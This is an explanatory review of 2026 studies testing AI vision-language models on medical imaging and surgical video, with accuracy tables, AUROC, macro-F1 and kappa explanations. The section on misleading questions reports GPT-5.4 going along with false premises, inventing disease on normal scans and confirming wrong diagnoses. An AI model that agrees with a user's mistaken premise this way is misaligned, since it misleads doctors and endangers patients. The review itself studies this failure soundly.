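A team of radiologists and engineers in Turkey ran a much larger test that included normal images. *Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization* (2026) covers 3,646 bone X-rays from a public dataset. About half showed no tumour, 1,589 showed a benign one and 228 a malignant one. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the team asked five models whether each X-ray showed a lesion and, if so, whether it was benign or malignant. The models worked zero-shot, meaning they had no training on the task and saw no worked examples. Four were general-purpose models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, plus the openly available DeepSeek-VL2. The fifth was Google's MedGemma 4B, a small medical VLM.

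| Model | Lesions flagged (sensitivity) | Normal X-rays cleared (specificity) | Malignant tumours labelled malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.9% | 91.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 20.1% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 3.8% | 85.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 82.3% | 53.3% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 62.0% | 53.3% | 2.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found nearly every lesion by answering "yes" for nearly every X-ray, so a "yes" raised the chance that an X-ray showed a lesion only from 49.8% to 50.6%. When choosing between no lesion, a benign lesion and a malignant lesion, it was right 30.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 48.4%. Both scored below the majority baseline of 50.2%, which a model would get by always giving the most common answer, "no lesion", without looking at the image.

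GPT-5.2 was clearly the best overall, scoring 75.8% on the three-way choice, but it recognised only about 66 of the 228 malignant tumours and missed the rest or labelled them benign. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught far more of them, but only about 11% of the tumours it labelled malignant were malignant. Neither model would be much use to a doctor deciding which patients to send to a cancer centre. If only 5% of the X-rays showed a lesion, about 30% of those GPT-5.2 flagged would actually have one.

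It's hard to tell from these figures how well each model can distinguish disease from healthy tissue. A task-specific program normally produces a score, and its maker chooses the score above which it raises an alarm. Lowering that cut-off catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. A chatbot that answers "yes" or "no" has a cut-off too, but nobody chose it and the user can't see it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be unable to tell a lesion from healthy bone, or it may be telling them apart fairly well but answering "yes" on even the weakest evidence. The prompt in this study didn't allow for an uncertain answer. Another prompt might have given quite different figures, and a user at home would have no way to know which prompt was more reliable.

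### Do newer models do better on whole scans?

Brain imaging clearly shows the gap between recognising an image and diagnosing disease from it. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on single MRI and CT images from public datasets. The models had to name the type of scan, the MRI setting, the plane of the slice, the disease and its subtype. The researchers tested all 20 on 30% of the images, kept 11 for a further 45%, and tested the best six on images that had not been used to select them. The final round guards against ranking a model first because it was lucky in the first round.

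The models identified the type of scan and the plane almost without error, but they were less accurate at diagnosis. They were most reliable on brain tumours, middling on stroke, and poor on multiple sclerosis and rarer abnormalities, and they had more trouble with subtypes than with broad categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat did best. The order of the conditions is roughly what one would expect if the models have trouble with fine detail, since a tumour often fills a good part of a slice, while the scars of multiple sclerosis can be small and scattered. Correctly labelling a scan as "an axial T2-weighted MRI of the brain" makes a chatbot sound like a radiologist, but it is almost no evidence that the diagnosis is right.

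*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and three from smaller rivals, in the versions available in October 2026. These fast models return a probability for each option the user supplies instead of writing an answer, which removes the hidden cut-off. The tests, again zero-shot, covered 86 tasks with 179,111 cases in all.

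The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen scan with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best of the four models on each task averaged 0.89 for recognising features such as anatomy and image quality, 0.84 for findings on single images, and 0.69 for findings in full CT and MRI scans. The AUROC was 0.54 for blood clots in the lung, 0.59 for fractures of the neck, and 0.48 for the type of a rib fracture. Because the best model for each task was picked after seeing the results, a hospital that had to choose one model in advance would do somewhat worse.

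The method may partly explain the models' trouble with full scans. The models received one slice at a time, and on yes-or-no questions the researchers used the highest probability from any slice as the answer for the whole scan. A false alarm on one slice could therefore give a normal scan a high score. But the same method gave an AUROC of 0.90 for bleeding in the head, so it can't be the full explanation. Fresh blood is bright on a head CT and often covers a fairly large area, whereas a clot in a lung artery can be a small grey gap in a bright vessel.

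Slower models that write out their answers might do better. On 32 of the text and single-image tasks, the ordinary GPT-6 Luna beat its fast version by 4.3 percentage points in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for each possible answer. The comparison didn't include full scans, where performance most needed to improve.

### What if the answer is already in the text?

The same four models did much better when the findings were written down. On findings stated in chest X-ray reports, the best model had an AUROC of 1.00. Yang and colleagues also compared the models with the best published result for each dataset, which often came from a model fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the same task. The zero-shot models matched or beat that result on 13 of 26 text tasks but only 8 of 35 imaging tasks. The best model staged lung tumours correctly from CT reports 78% of the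 time, compared with 67% for models that other researchers had fine-tuned for this task.

Some tasks are hard for the models even when the information is given as text. When they had to judge from a written description how urgently an emergency patient needed care, the best model was right 56% of the time, compared with 85% for triage nurses. The models were good at finding what a report states but less good at weighing several facts against each other.

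ITN's *Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4, an older general-purpose model, searched more than 400 radiology reports for critical findings, which a radiologist should phone through to another doctor. The prompt included a few worked examples. Of the findings GPT-4 flagged as critical, 90% were, and it caught 87% of all critical findings. It could prevent some dangerous delays as a second check on a busy department's reports, but as the only check it would miss about one critical finding in eight.

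Proofreading a report for contradictions is a similar task, but it requires the model to compare two statements. Proofreading also can't catch an overlooked tumour, because the omission doesn't make the report contradict itself.

### Do models built for radiology do better?

On brain scans, the best evidence that they do comes from the University of Michigan. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) built a medical VLM called Neuro-VL from nearly a million MRI and CT studies of about 450,000 patients, collected at their hospital between 1995 and 2025. Unlike most of the models discussed so far, it takes in a whole examination. Its visual encoder combines information within each slice, then across the slices of a scan, then across all the scans in the study. The team first trained the encoder to match scans with radiologists' reports. They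 then connected it to an openly available language model and trained the two on 740,000 question-and-answer examples that GPT-5 models had written from the reports.

To test Neuro-VL, the team assembled 31,975 questions with fixed answers about where an abnormality was, what it looked like and what disease it represented. The scans came from Michigan patients excluded from the training data and from 24 public datasets covering 21 countries. Neuro-VL beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 16 of the 17 question groups, and its average lead across all 17 was 15.9 percentage points. It led Google's openly available Gemma 4 by 16.9 points. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was largest on children's scans, where Neuro-VL was right 89.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 61.8%.

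The team also had the models write 3,933 full reports. A language model compared each report with the radiologist's, checking for important findings and unsupported statements, and Neuro-VL's reports beat GPT-5.4's 2.4 times as often as they lost. After more training on pairs of old and new scans, Neuro-VL was 96.9% accurate at judging whether a disease had progressed, compared with 86.5% for GPT-5.4. It was much worse at measuring tumours. Its estimates of their dimensions were off by 7 to 9 millimetres on average, so a radiologist could not rely on them to detect a few millimetres of growth.

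The study also tested how the models respond to misleading questions. Doctors who request a scan usually write what they suspect on the form, and the suspicion is often wrong. The researchers took 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal and asked about them in three ways. With a neutral question, Neuro-VL avoided inventing serious disease in 96.1% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 87.7%. When the question assumed an abnormality, Neuro-VL scored 95.6% and GPT-5.4 64.1%. When the question also specified where the abnormality was, Neuro-VL scored 97.3% and GPT-5.4 51.4%, which means that GPT-5.4 went along with the false premise on almost half of the normal scans.

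The researchers then used 246 brain MRIs that showed either a glioma, a type of brain tumour, or an area of dead tissue from a stroke. When the question contained the correct diagnosis, GPT-5.4 gave a reading compatible with that diagnosis in 99.6% of cases and Neuro-VL in 95.1%. When the question contained a wrong diagnosis, GPT-5.4 still gave a reading compatible with the correct one in only 44.5% of cases, compared with 90.2% for Neuro-VL. GPT-5.4's 99.6% is therefore weak evidence that it can read the scans, since it could get most of that score by agreeing with the question. A surgeon who asks such a model to confirm a suspected diagnosis will often get a confirmation even if the diagnosis is wrong.

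GPT-5.4 did better when the misleading information came as background about the patient, followed by a neutral question. In these cases, it did not invent disease on 73% to 89% of normal scans, depending on the type of background, compared with 94% to almost 100% for Neuro-VL. This suggests that a careful user could reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by asking neutral questions.

Neuro-VL's lead is slightly less convincing because the same team built the model, the test and the automated judge. The team also trained Neuro-VL on examples of correcting false premises, so its resistance to them may come as much from that training as from the million studies. If so, OpenAI or Google could train a general-purpose model to do the same without any hospital's archive. The test compared models with each other and used radiologists' reports mainly as the answer key, so beating GPT-5.4 doesn't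 show that Neuro-VL matches a neuroradiologist.

On chest X-rays, the advantage of medical training is much less uniform. In a 2026 study in the American Journal of Roentgenology, radiologists compared the reports that three AI systems built for radiology and the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 wrote for 212 chest X-rays. Harrison.Rad 1 did best, and its maker, Harrison.ai, has publicised the results. According to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), every radiologist preferred Harrison.Rad 1's reports most often (39% to 67% of the time) and Gemini's least often (6% to 9%). *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts* (Seah) adds that radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports and between 16% and 57% of the other systems'.

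These authors all work for Harrison.ai, and their main conclusion is that specialised models perform better. Their figures on hallucination, meaning invented content, only partly support this. The rate was 5.7% for Harrison.Rad 1 and 10.8% for Gemini 2.5, but 19.3% for Microsoft's MAIRA-2 and 53.8% for MedRAX, both of which are built for chest X-rays. A hospital that chose MedRAX over Gemini 2.5 because it was designed for radiology could have ended up with about five times the hallucination rate.

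Medical VLMs differ just as widely when they are compared with radiologists. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists rated the models' reports and those written by the hospital's doctors, without knowing which was which. They found an unacceptable and clinically significant error in 13.9% of the doctors' reports. For the models, the figure ranged from 5.3% for AIRead, a commercial product, to 43.0% for Lingshu, from Alibaba. MedGemma's was 16.8%.

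AIRead's result is impressive, but one of the study's authors works for AIRead's maker, and the study compared the model with hurried emergency reports. These reports had a median length of five words, and trainees wrote most of those from before March 2024. The comparison is fair if the model would replace such reports, but it doesn't show that AIRead outperforms a specialist who takes time over the image. The study also included no general-purpose model, so it doesn't support using ChatGPT on a chest X-ray.

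Abnormal images are harder for these systems than normal ones. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which introduced MedGemma, experts rated 68% of the model's reports on normal chest X-rays as equal or superior to the original reports, but only 49% of its reports on abnormal ones. A test with many normal X-rays will therefore make such a model look more accurate than it is for patients with abnormal X-rays, who most need a correct report.

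In September 2026, the journal Science published *RADAR*, which describes a "generalist" model for abdominal CT scans. RADAR is a medical VLM, and it is general only in comparison with programs that look for one disease. It learned from more than 400,000 examinations and their reports, and it scores each new scan separately for each of 146 findings. According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, its average AUROC was 0.913 in almost 40,000 examinations, and on scans of 300 patients it did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists.

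Two months later, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) published an outside test of RADAR, *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*. They ran it on 517 patients with a known liver tumour to see whether it could identify the kind of tumour, a question radiologists face constantly. They took the highest of RADAR's scores for the four possible kinds as its answer. It was right 54.4% of the time, and it labelled 129 of the 421 malignant tumours as haemangiomas, harmless growths of blood vessels that doctors usually leave alone.

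This doesn't contradict the Science paper, because RADAR had learned to judge whether each finding was present, one at a time, and had not been trained to choose between them. When Yamagishi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that RADAR computes internally for the liver, using all four phases of the scan, accuracy rose to 79.9% and the classifier mislabelled only five malignant tumours as haemangiomas. Most of the information needed to tell the tumours apart was already inside the model, but its standard output didn't include it.

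They also tested Merlin, another model for abdominal CT. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) had reported that Merlin outperformed similar tools on tasks those tools were specifically built for. On three kinds of malignant liver tumour, Merlin was right 45.6% of the time, whereas always answering "metastasis" would have been right 52% of the time. The test was somewhat unfair to Merlin, because its outputs are billing-style diagnosis codes that match the tumour types only loosely.

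Yamagishi and colleagues tried their improved version of RADAR on 82 scans from another hospital. Accuracy fell to 65.9%, though most of the errors were of the less dangerous kind. It classified 14 of the 35 haemangiomas as malignant and none of the 47 malignant tumours as harmless. Adjusting it with some of the new hospital's scans raised accuracy to 76.8%, but it then classified six of the 47 malignant tumours as harmless.

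## How well do general-purpose models understand surgery?

A model would have to recognise the instrument, the tissue it is touching and the stage of the operation, and then judge whether cutting is safe, before it could warn a surgeon who is about to cut the wrong duct. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, on recorded video. General-purpose models are unreliable at nearly all of them, though some models are far better than others. They tend to be better at explaining surgery than at recognising what is happening in the video.

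### Can the models name the instruments?

People quickly learn to name surgical instruments. *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI* (Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues, 2026) used 67,634 video frames from 66 operations in which surgeons reached the base of the skull through the nose. Three workers at a labelling company, none with clinical experience, studied descriptions and example pictures before marking which of 31 instruments and materials appeared in each frame. Reviewers had to correct fewer than 10% of the frames.

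The team gave the same task to 19 openly available models released between September 2023 and September 2025. They ranged in size from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Each model received the list of 31 names and had to return the names of the tools visible in the frame. An answer counted only if the whole set was right, so a model that named the suction tube but missed the drill beside it got no credit for that frame.

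On 20,016 frames from 13 operations, only one of 19 models beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B scored 14.5%, and the baseline scored 13.4%. The other models scored between 0.1% and 11.0%. MedGemma, which Google built from its general-purpose model Gemma 3, scored 6.4%, lower than Gemma 3's 9.8%.

Some models lost points for their formatting. The scoring software rejected answers that were malformed or contained a name not on the list. It rejected 41.7% of one model's answers but only 0.8% of Gemma 3's, so nearly all of Gemma 3's errors were about the instruments.

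Fine-tuning helped much more than size did. After training on 47,618 frames from the other 53 operations, Gemma 3 scored 51.1%. YOLOv12-m, a task-specific detector with 26 million parameters (about a thousandth as many as Gemma 3), scored 54.7%. The detector's training labels included each instrument's location, while Gemma's gave only the names. Another small network trained only on names scored 39.6%, so the detector's narrow lead over Gemma may come more from its labels than its design. All three still got a large share of frames wrong on a task that untrained people can learn.

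Skobelev and colleagues could not send these private videos to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so they tested those companies' models on CholecT50, a public collection of videos of 50 keyhole gallbladder removals. The models had to name only six types of instrument.

| Model | Frames with every instrument right |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned | 83.0% |
| YOLOv12-m, task-specific | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% |
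| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.4% |
| Majority baseline ("grasper and hook") | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 6.9% |

The general-purpose models differ so much that an average over them would mean little. They also rank differently than on bone X-rays, where GPT-5.2 did better than Gemini 3 Flash, so a hospital can't choose a model for surgery by its results in radiology. The margins of error that Skobelev and colleagues give, all below one percentage point, are too small because the 19,923 frames come from only ten operations.

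### Would bigger models solve the problem?

Skobelev and colleagues argue that surgical AI mainly needs more specialised data, and that larger models and more computing power will not be enough. Among the 19 openly available models, accuracy rose only slowly with size. When the team increased the number of parameters that fine-tuning could adjust in Gemma 3 from 4.7 million to 2.4 billion, accuracy on the training frames rose from 35.9% to 98.6%, but accuracy on new operations never reached 40%. Gemma had largely memorised the 53 training operations. Some instruments used in the new operations were also almost absent from the training data. The aspirating dissector, for example, appeared in 88 training frames and 2,319 test frames.

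This is good evidence that 53 operations are too few. It is weaker evidence about scaling, because the experiment changed how much of one model could adapt, not its size or original training. The training was also short. With the largest setting, accuracy on new operations was 39.6% after three passes through the data and 51.1%, the figure reported above, after ten. When the team repeated the experiment on the gallbladder videos, accuracy on new operations rose steadily from 64.7% to 85.1%.

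The Gemini result is even harder to reconcile with the claim. Gemini 3 Flash, with no fine-tuning, was right on ten times as many gallbladder frames as Gemma 3. The way Google built Gemini evidently made it better at recognizing surgical instruments, perhaps just because Google used more data and computing power.

Skobelev and colleagues point out that the models may have trained on CholecT50, which is public. A model that had already seen these videos with their labels could score 69% on them and much less on a new hospital's recordings. Testing on the private neurosurgical videos could settle the question, but the team could not send them to Google. Size alone is unlikely to explain the scores, since Flash, Google's lighter model, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini scores weaken the claim that scaling is not enough, but they don't refute it.

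### Where is the instrument, and what is it doing?

A model that correctly names a hook is of little help unless it can also identify where the hook is and what it is touching. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, tested these abilities in 17 models, zero-shot, using SurgKnowBench, which combines 11 public datasets covering seven kinds of operation into 376,602 test items. The only two proprietary models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would perform.

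For several tasks the benchmark uses a score called macro-F1. The F1 score for one instrument combines the share of the model's mentions of it that are right with the share of its appearances that the model mentions:

F1 = 2 × correct mentions / (2 × correct mentions + false mentions + missed appearances)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all the instruments, so rare instruments count as much as common ones. If a grasper appears in 80 of 100 frames and a clip applier in 5, a model that answers "grasper" every time has an F1 of 89% for the grasper and 0% for the clip applier, which gives a macro-F1 of 44%. The low score is appropriate because the clip applier appears just when the surgeon is about to seal a duct or an artery.

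Sixteen of the 17 models beat the majority baseline of 13.5% at naming instruments, but the best, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached only 26.1%. Locating instruments was harder. The model had to name the instrument and draw a box around it that overlapped enough with the correct box. The best F1 was 22.7%, and the two proprietary models and three medical VLMs all scored 1.6% or less.

In *Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Tool Detection*, Poudel, Simon and Linte (2026) tested three small, openly available models on 1,125 frames from robotic prostate operations. LLaVA 1.5 reported all seven possible instruments in every frame and placed its bounding boxes more or less at random. InternVL3.5 made few predictions and missed 2,623 of the 2,861 instruments. Qwen2.5 missed 1,170, and fine-tuning cut that to 329.

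Researchers describe each use of an instrument as a triplet of instrument, action and target, such as "grasper, retract, gallbladder". Surgeons would need a warning system to identify at least these three things, since a hook that routinely cuts the tissue around the gallbladder would cause a disaster if it cut the common bile duct. The best model in SurgKnowBench, InternVL2.5-78B, scored only 4.9% macro-F1 on complete triplets. It scored 34.5% on the instrument alone, 23.5% on the action and 15.1% on the target, so it was worst at identifying the tissue, the part that matters most for safety.

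The measure is harsh because there are 100 possible triplets and many are rare. Training models on surgery has not solved the problem either. In *SurgAtlas*, Bellos, Hardin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a very large collection of surgical videos, and it scored 5.5% on a different measure of triplet recognition, compared with 2.6% for GPT-4o. In *SurgXBench*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models trained on surgery often relied on weak contextual cues instead of clinically meaningful parts of the image.

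A single frame also doesn't show movement. *An Approach to Enriching Surgical Video Datasets for Fine-Grained Spatial-Temporal Understanding* (Maack and Schlaefer, 2026) introduces SurgSTU, a test made from clips of 20 to 30 seconds. It includes questions such as when an instrument enters and leaves the picture and where it is at each moment. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 25.0% on these questions, and 45.0% when the prompt also listed the possible instruments, actions and tissues and gave one worked example. Qwen3-VL 2B, a much smaller model that can run on a single graphics card, scored 60.9% after fine-tuning.

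Maack and Schlaefer attribute part of the gain from the worked example to formatting, since their software needed times and coordinates in a set form. That part of the gain would matter less to a surgeon. The fine-tuned model was trained and tested on the same two kinds of operation, gallbladder and prostate, so it may do worse on others.

### What stage has the operation reached?

Surgeons divide an operation into phases, such as freeing the gallbladder's duct and artery, clipping and cutting them, and detaching the gallbladder from the liver. In SurgKnowBench, the best model identified the phase correctly 24.8% of the time, averaged over seven datasets. Always naming the most common phase would have scored 29.9%. However, the models saw only one frame, without the earlier steps that a surgeon would know about, and a grasper holding the gallbladder could appear in almost any phase.

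Larger models do better, at least on common operations. Bellos and colleagues cite macro-F1 scores on gallbladder videos of 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for GPT-5.1. Their own fine-tuned model, SurgAtlas-VLM, scored 68.2%. On videos of stomach bypass surgery, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22%, GPT-5.1 scored 13% and SurgAtlas-VLM scored 40%.

*HeiCo-FOCUS* (October 2026) reports results for newer models on long surgical videos. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 59.4% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.3%, nearly 30 percentage points above the baseline. Gemini 3 Flash, the best zero-shot model on the instruments in CholecT50, scored 49.1%, so Google's models have improved noticeably. But five of the ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5, scored within 6 points of the baseline. None of the ten was satisfactory at finding when something happened in a video. That would be a serious weakness in a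 tool for reviewing operations, because a surgeon looking into a complication usually wants to find the moment it began.

### Is it safe to cut?

In keyhole gallbladder removal, surgeons try to reach the "critical view of safety" before they cut the duct and artery that supply the gallbladder. The surgeon Steven Strasberg proposed it as a guard against cutting the wrong duct. Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures*, list its three criteria:

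- The surgeon can see two structures, and only two, entering the gallbladder.
- The surgeon has separated the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver.
- The surgeon has cleared the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the gallbladder's duct, the main duct from the liver and the liver itself, so that the structures in it are visible.

SurgKnowBench has 96 items on the critical view. Each model received up to 16 images from a stretch of video and scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Three small models with no surgical training agreed with the human experts on 71.2% of the scores, which is exactly the majority baseline. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of one of them, InternVL2.5-8B, and found that it kept giving the most common score for each criterion, whatever the images showed.

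A measure called kappa exposes this. It compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each score:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose experts judge the view inadequate in 71 of 100 operations and adequate in 29. A model that answers "inadequate" every time is right in 71 cases, but chance agreement is also 71%, so its kappa is 0.

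Model B passes 20 of the 29 adequate views and 20 of the 71 inadequate ones. It is right in 20 + 51 = 71 of the 100 cases, the same accuracy as Model A. Because it labels 40% of the views adequate, chance agreement is 0.40 × 0.29 + 0.60 × 0.71, or 54%, and its kappa is (0.71 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.37. Unlike Model A, Model B has some ability to distinguish adequate views from inadequate ones. It would still be dangerous to rely on, since half of the views it passes are inadequate.

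Zhang and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalises a two-step error on the scale four times as heavily as a one-step error. The three models with 71.2% accuracy all had a kappa of 0. A hospital that chose by accuracy would have picked a model that ignored the images. The highest kappa among the 17 models was 0.08, from Qwen3-VL-32B, whose accuracy was only 31.6%.

GPT-4o-mini and Lingshu, a medical VLM, often marked criteria as met when the experts had given low scores. Their accuracy was 15.6% and 9.4%, respectively, below the 32.8% from random answers. Passing an inadequate view is more dangerous than always finding the view inadequate, because it could encourage a surgeon to cut too early. Surgeons would get annoyed with a model that never passed a view and switch it off.

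Specialised models are not much better at this so far. Park and colleagues trained a surgical model, ZEN, on more than 4 million frames and fine-tuned it to judge the three criteria, but its macro-F1 was 33.2%. Bellos and colleagues report 77.7% accuracy for SurgAtlas-VLM on another dataset, but they give neither kappa nor a majority baseline, so the figure is hard to interpret. In the same comparison, a surgical model and a general-purpose one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both scored 82.4% on the second criterion. That could be a coincidence, but it would also happen if both gave the same answer every time.

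A low average error can also be misleading when models judge a surgeon's skill, because the experts' ratings, from 1 to 5 for qualities such as tissue handling and efficiency, cluster around the middle of the scale. Always giving the most common rating is off by only 0.63 points on average, and none of the 17 models did better. The highest kappa was 0.14, so none of them could sensibly be used to grade a trainee.

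Macro-F1 can also mislead. GPT-4o-mini had the best macro-F1 of the 17 models at recognising what the surgeon's instruments were doing, 27.1% against 17.6% for a baseline that always gives the most common answer. But it got the complete set of actions right in only 24.9% of frames, against 77.3% for the baseline. GPT-4o-mini recognised more of the rare actions but made many more mistakes on the common one. A single score can't show whether the gain outweighs the extra mistakes, so a hospital would need to see the results for each action.

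### Do reference books and visual tools help?

Zhang and colleagues' second test, SurgAgentGym, let models look things up, as trainee surgeons do. It turned each model into an agent, which can take several steps, such as using software tools, before it answers. One tool outlined and numbered the objects in an image. The other searched a library of 74,315 items from textbooks, clinical guidelines, tutorial videos and annotated cases. The 16 agents used the same two small proprietary models, 12 openly available general-purpose models and two medical VLMs.

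On 952 hard items, 15 of the 16 models named instruments better as agents with tools than they had without tools. All 14 openly available models, including the medical ones, also improved at recognising actions, but GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 17.7 and 7.6 percentage points. This contrast is partly due to Zhang and colleagues choosing the items that a panel of openly available models had done worst on, which left those models less room to fall than the proprietary ones.

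The team also ran a fairer comparison on five models, keeping the prompt the same and only switching the tools on or off. The tools added between 1.4 and 9.7 points on naming instruments and between 4.6 and 26.2 points on recognising actions. On the critical view of safety and surgical skill, some models improved and others got worse. The tools therefore helped more with seeing than with judging, even though the library contained a lot of written advice on judging.

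Tools can also make models perform worse. When the two proprietary models tried to recognise actions, the outlining tool returned nothing usable at least 90% of the time. GPT-4o-mini recognised 76% of the cases of "hold", the most common action, without tools, but 7% as an agent. In some of the safety items, a passage from a guideline overrode a correct reading of the image.

Stronger models may make better use of such help. *MedClaw* (2026) describes an agent that can replay, crop and inspect parts of a long video and look up medical knowledge. On long neurosurgical videos, the agent improved on Gemini 3.5 Flash's single-pass answers in every quality measured. Even in a single pass, general-purpose models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better on these videos than SurgVidLM, a VLM built for surgery, so specialised training doesn't guarantee an advantage on operations it didn't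 cover.

### Are they better at explaining than at seeing?

The clearest evidence comes from SurgAtlas. Bellos and colleagues collected 15,291 surgical videos from YouTube, including 6,182 of open surgery, in which the surgeon works through a large cut instead of with a camera and thin instruments. A language model wrote questions about short clips, mostly based on the surgeons' narration. Two surgical residents checked a sample, and the team kept the 2,890 questions that both accepted. GPT-5 answered from four frames of each clip, and another language model graded its answers.

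| Type of question | GPT-5, keyhole | GPT-5, open | SurgAtlas-VLM, keyhole | SurgAtlas-VLM, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is visible | 34.0% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| What is happening | 39.9% | 32.5% | 42.7% | 36.0% |
| Why the surgeon is doing it | 49.2% | 51.2% | 39.9% | 38.5% |
| Order of steps and what comes next | 38.7% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 41.3% |
| Which structures are at risk | 45.1% | 67.2% | 58.8% | 68.9% |
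| All questions | 39.2% | 37.6% | 42.9% | 39.3% |

GPT-5 beat SurgAtlas-VLM by about 10 points on questions about the reasons for a surgeon's actions, but trailed it on all the others. The newer GPT-5.1 showed much the same pattern. Bellos and colleagues attribute the lead to the broad knowledge that very large models acquire in training. "Why" questions may also reveal enough to be answered without the video. For example, anyone who has read about surgery can explain why surgeons clip an artery before cutting it. On the other questions, SurgAtlas-VLM had an advantage because the same process produced its training questions and the test.

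Skobelev and colleagues saw a similar gap in a small preliminary experiment. Language models gave almost entirely correct answers to written questions about pituitary tumour surgery, although such models had failed to name the instruments in videos of it. A surgeon who reads a fluent, correct explanation of a step may wrongly assume that the model has recognised the step on the screen. In keyhole surgery, GPT-5 was wrong about half the time even on the subject where it scored highest.

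All the general-purpose models scored lower overall on open surgery than on keyhole surgery, by 1.6 points for GPT-5, 3.4 for GPT-5.1 and 3.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference is small and uneven, and GPT-5 did better on open surgery in three of the five categories. The large gap on structures at risk is probably based on few questions, since the percentages are consistent with only about 50 or 60 questions in each group.

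When Bellos and colleagues trained their model only on keyhole videos, it scored 29.1% on open surgery, compared with 38.9% when they trained it only on open surgery. Videos of open operations have wider views, changing light and several people's hands in the picture. CholecT50 and most other public datasets contain only keyhole or robotic surgery, so good results on them would not show that a model can follow an open operation.

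### Could a general-purpose model work during an operation?

All of these studies used recordings. None had a general-purpose model advise a surgeon before or during a real operation, and none measured whether the model's advice changed what a surgeon did or how a patient fared.

Delay would also matter in live use, but a test on recorded frames doesn't penalise it. GPT-5 took about a minute per RadLE image on its highest reasoning setting. Newer models may be faster, but a surgeon can clip and cut a duct in less than a minute. Methods that improve accuracy, such as replaying the video or searching a library, also take extra time. Skobelev and colleagues note that computation and delay grow with the number of parameters, which gives a small detector like YOLOv12-m a clear advantage in speed.

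To use a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, a hospital would also have to send a continuous recording of the operation to a data centre run by the company or its partners. This requires the patient's permission and a reliable connection, and the recording may show faces and screens in the room whenever the surgeon takes the camera out of the body to clean it. A hospital can avoid these problems by running an openly available model on its own computers, as Skobelev and colleagues did with their private videos. Without fine-tuning, though, those models could barely name an instrument. Fine-tuning them takes thousands of labelled frames, and a hospital that has those could train a small detector instead.

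Having a model write the operative note after surgery avoids the delay but still requires transferring data. *Vision-language models for automated video analysis and documentation in laparoscopic surgery* reports 2024 tests in which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote reports from videos of 15 gallbladder and 15 appendix removals. Both models detected the clips on blood vessels every time. But Gemini's reports, which were more accurate than GPT-4o's, scored only about 70% for correctness, and GPT-4o graded the severity of appendicitis correctly in 40% of cases. With reports of that quality, a surgeon would have to check every sentence against memory or the video, which could easily take longer than dictating the note. Both models are now old, and their successors may do better.

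## Do the models base their answers on the image?

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. If the question is what the clip applier is doing in a surgical video, "clipping" is a good guess from the tool's name alone. Patient details in the question can also suggest a diagnosis, since a heavy smoker who coughs up blood may well have lung cancer. And if a teaching case has been online for years, a model may have learned its diagnosis in training.

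Accuracy alone can't show whether a model read the scan or reached its answer by one of these routes. Researchers therefore remove or alter the image but keep the question, or reword the question but keep the image, and check whether the answer changes when it should.

### How far can a model get without the image?

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did this by learning patterns in the benchmark's wording that predicted the answers.

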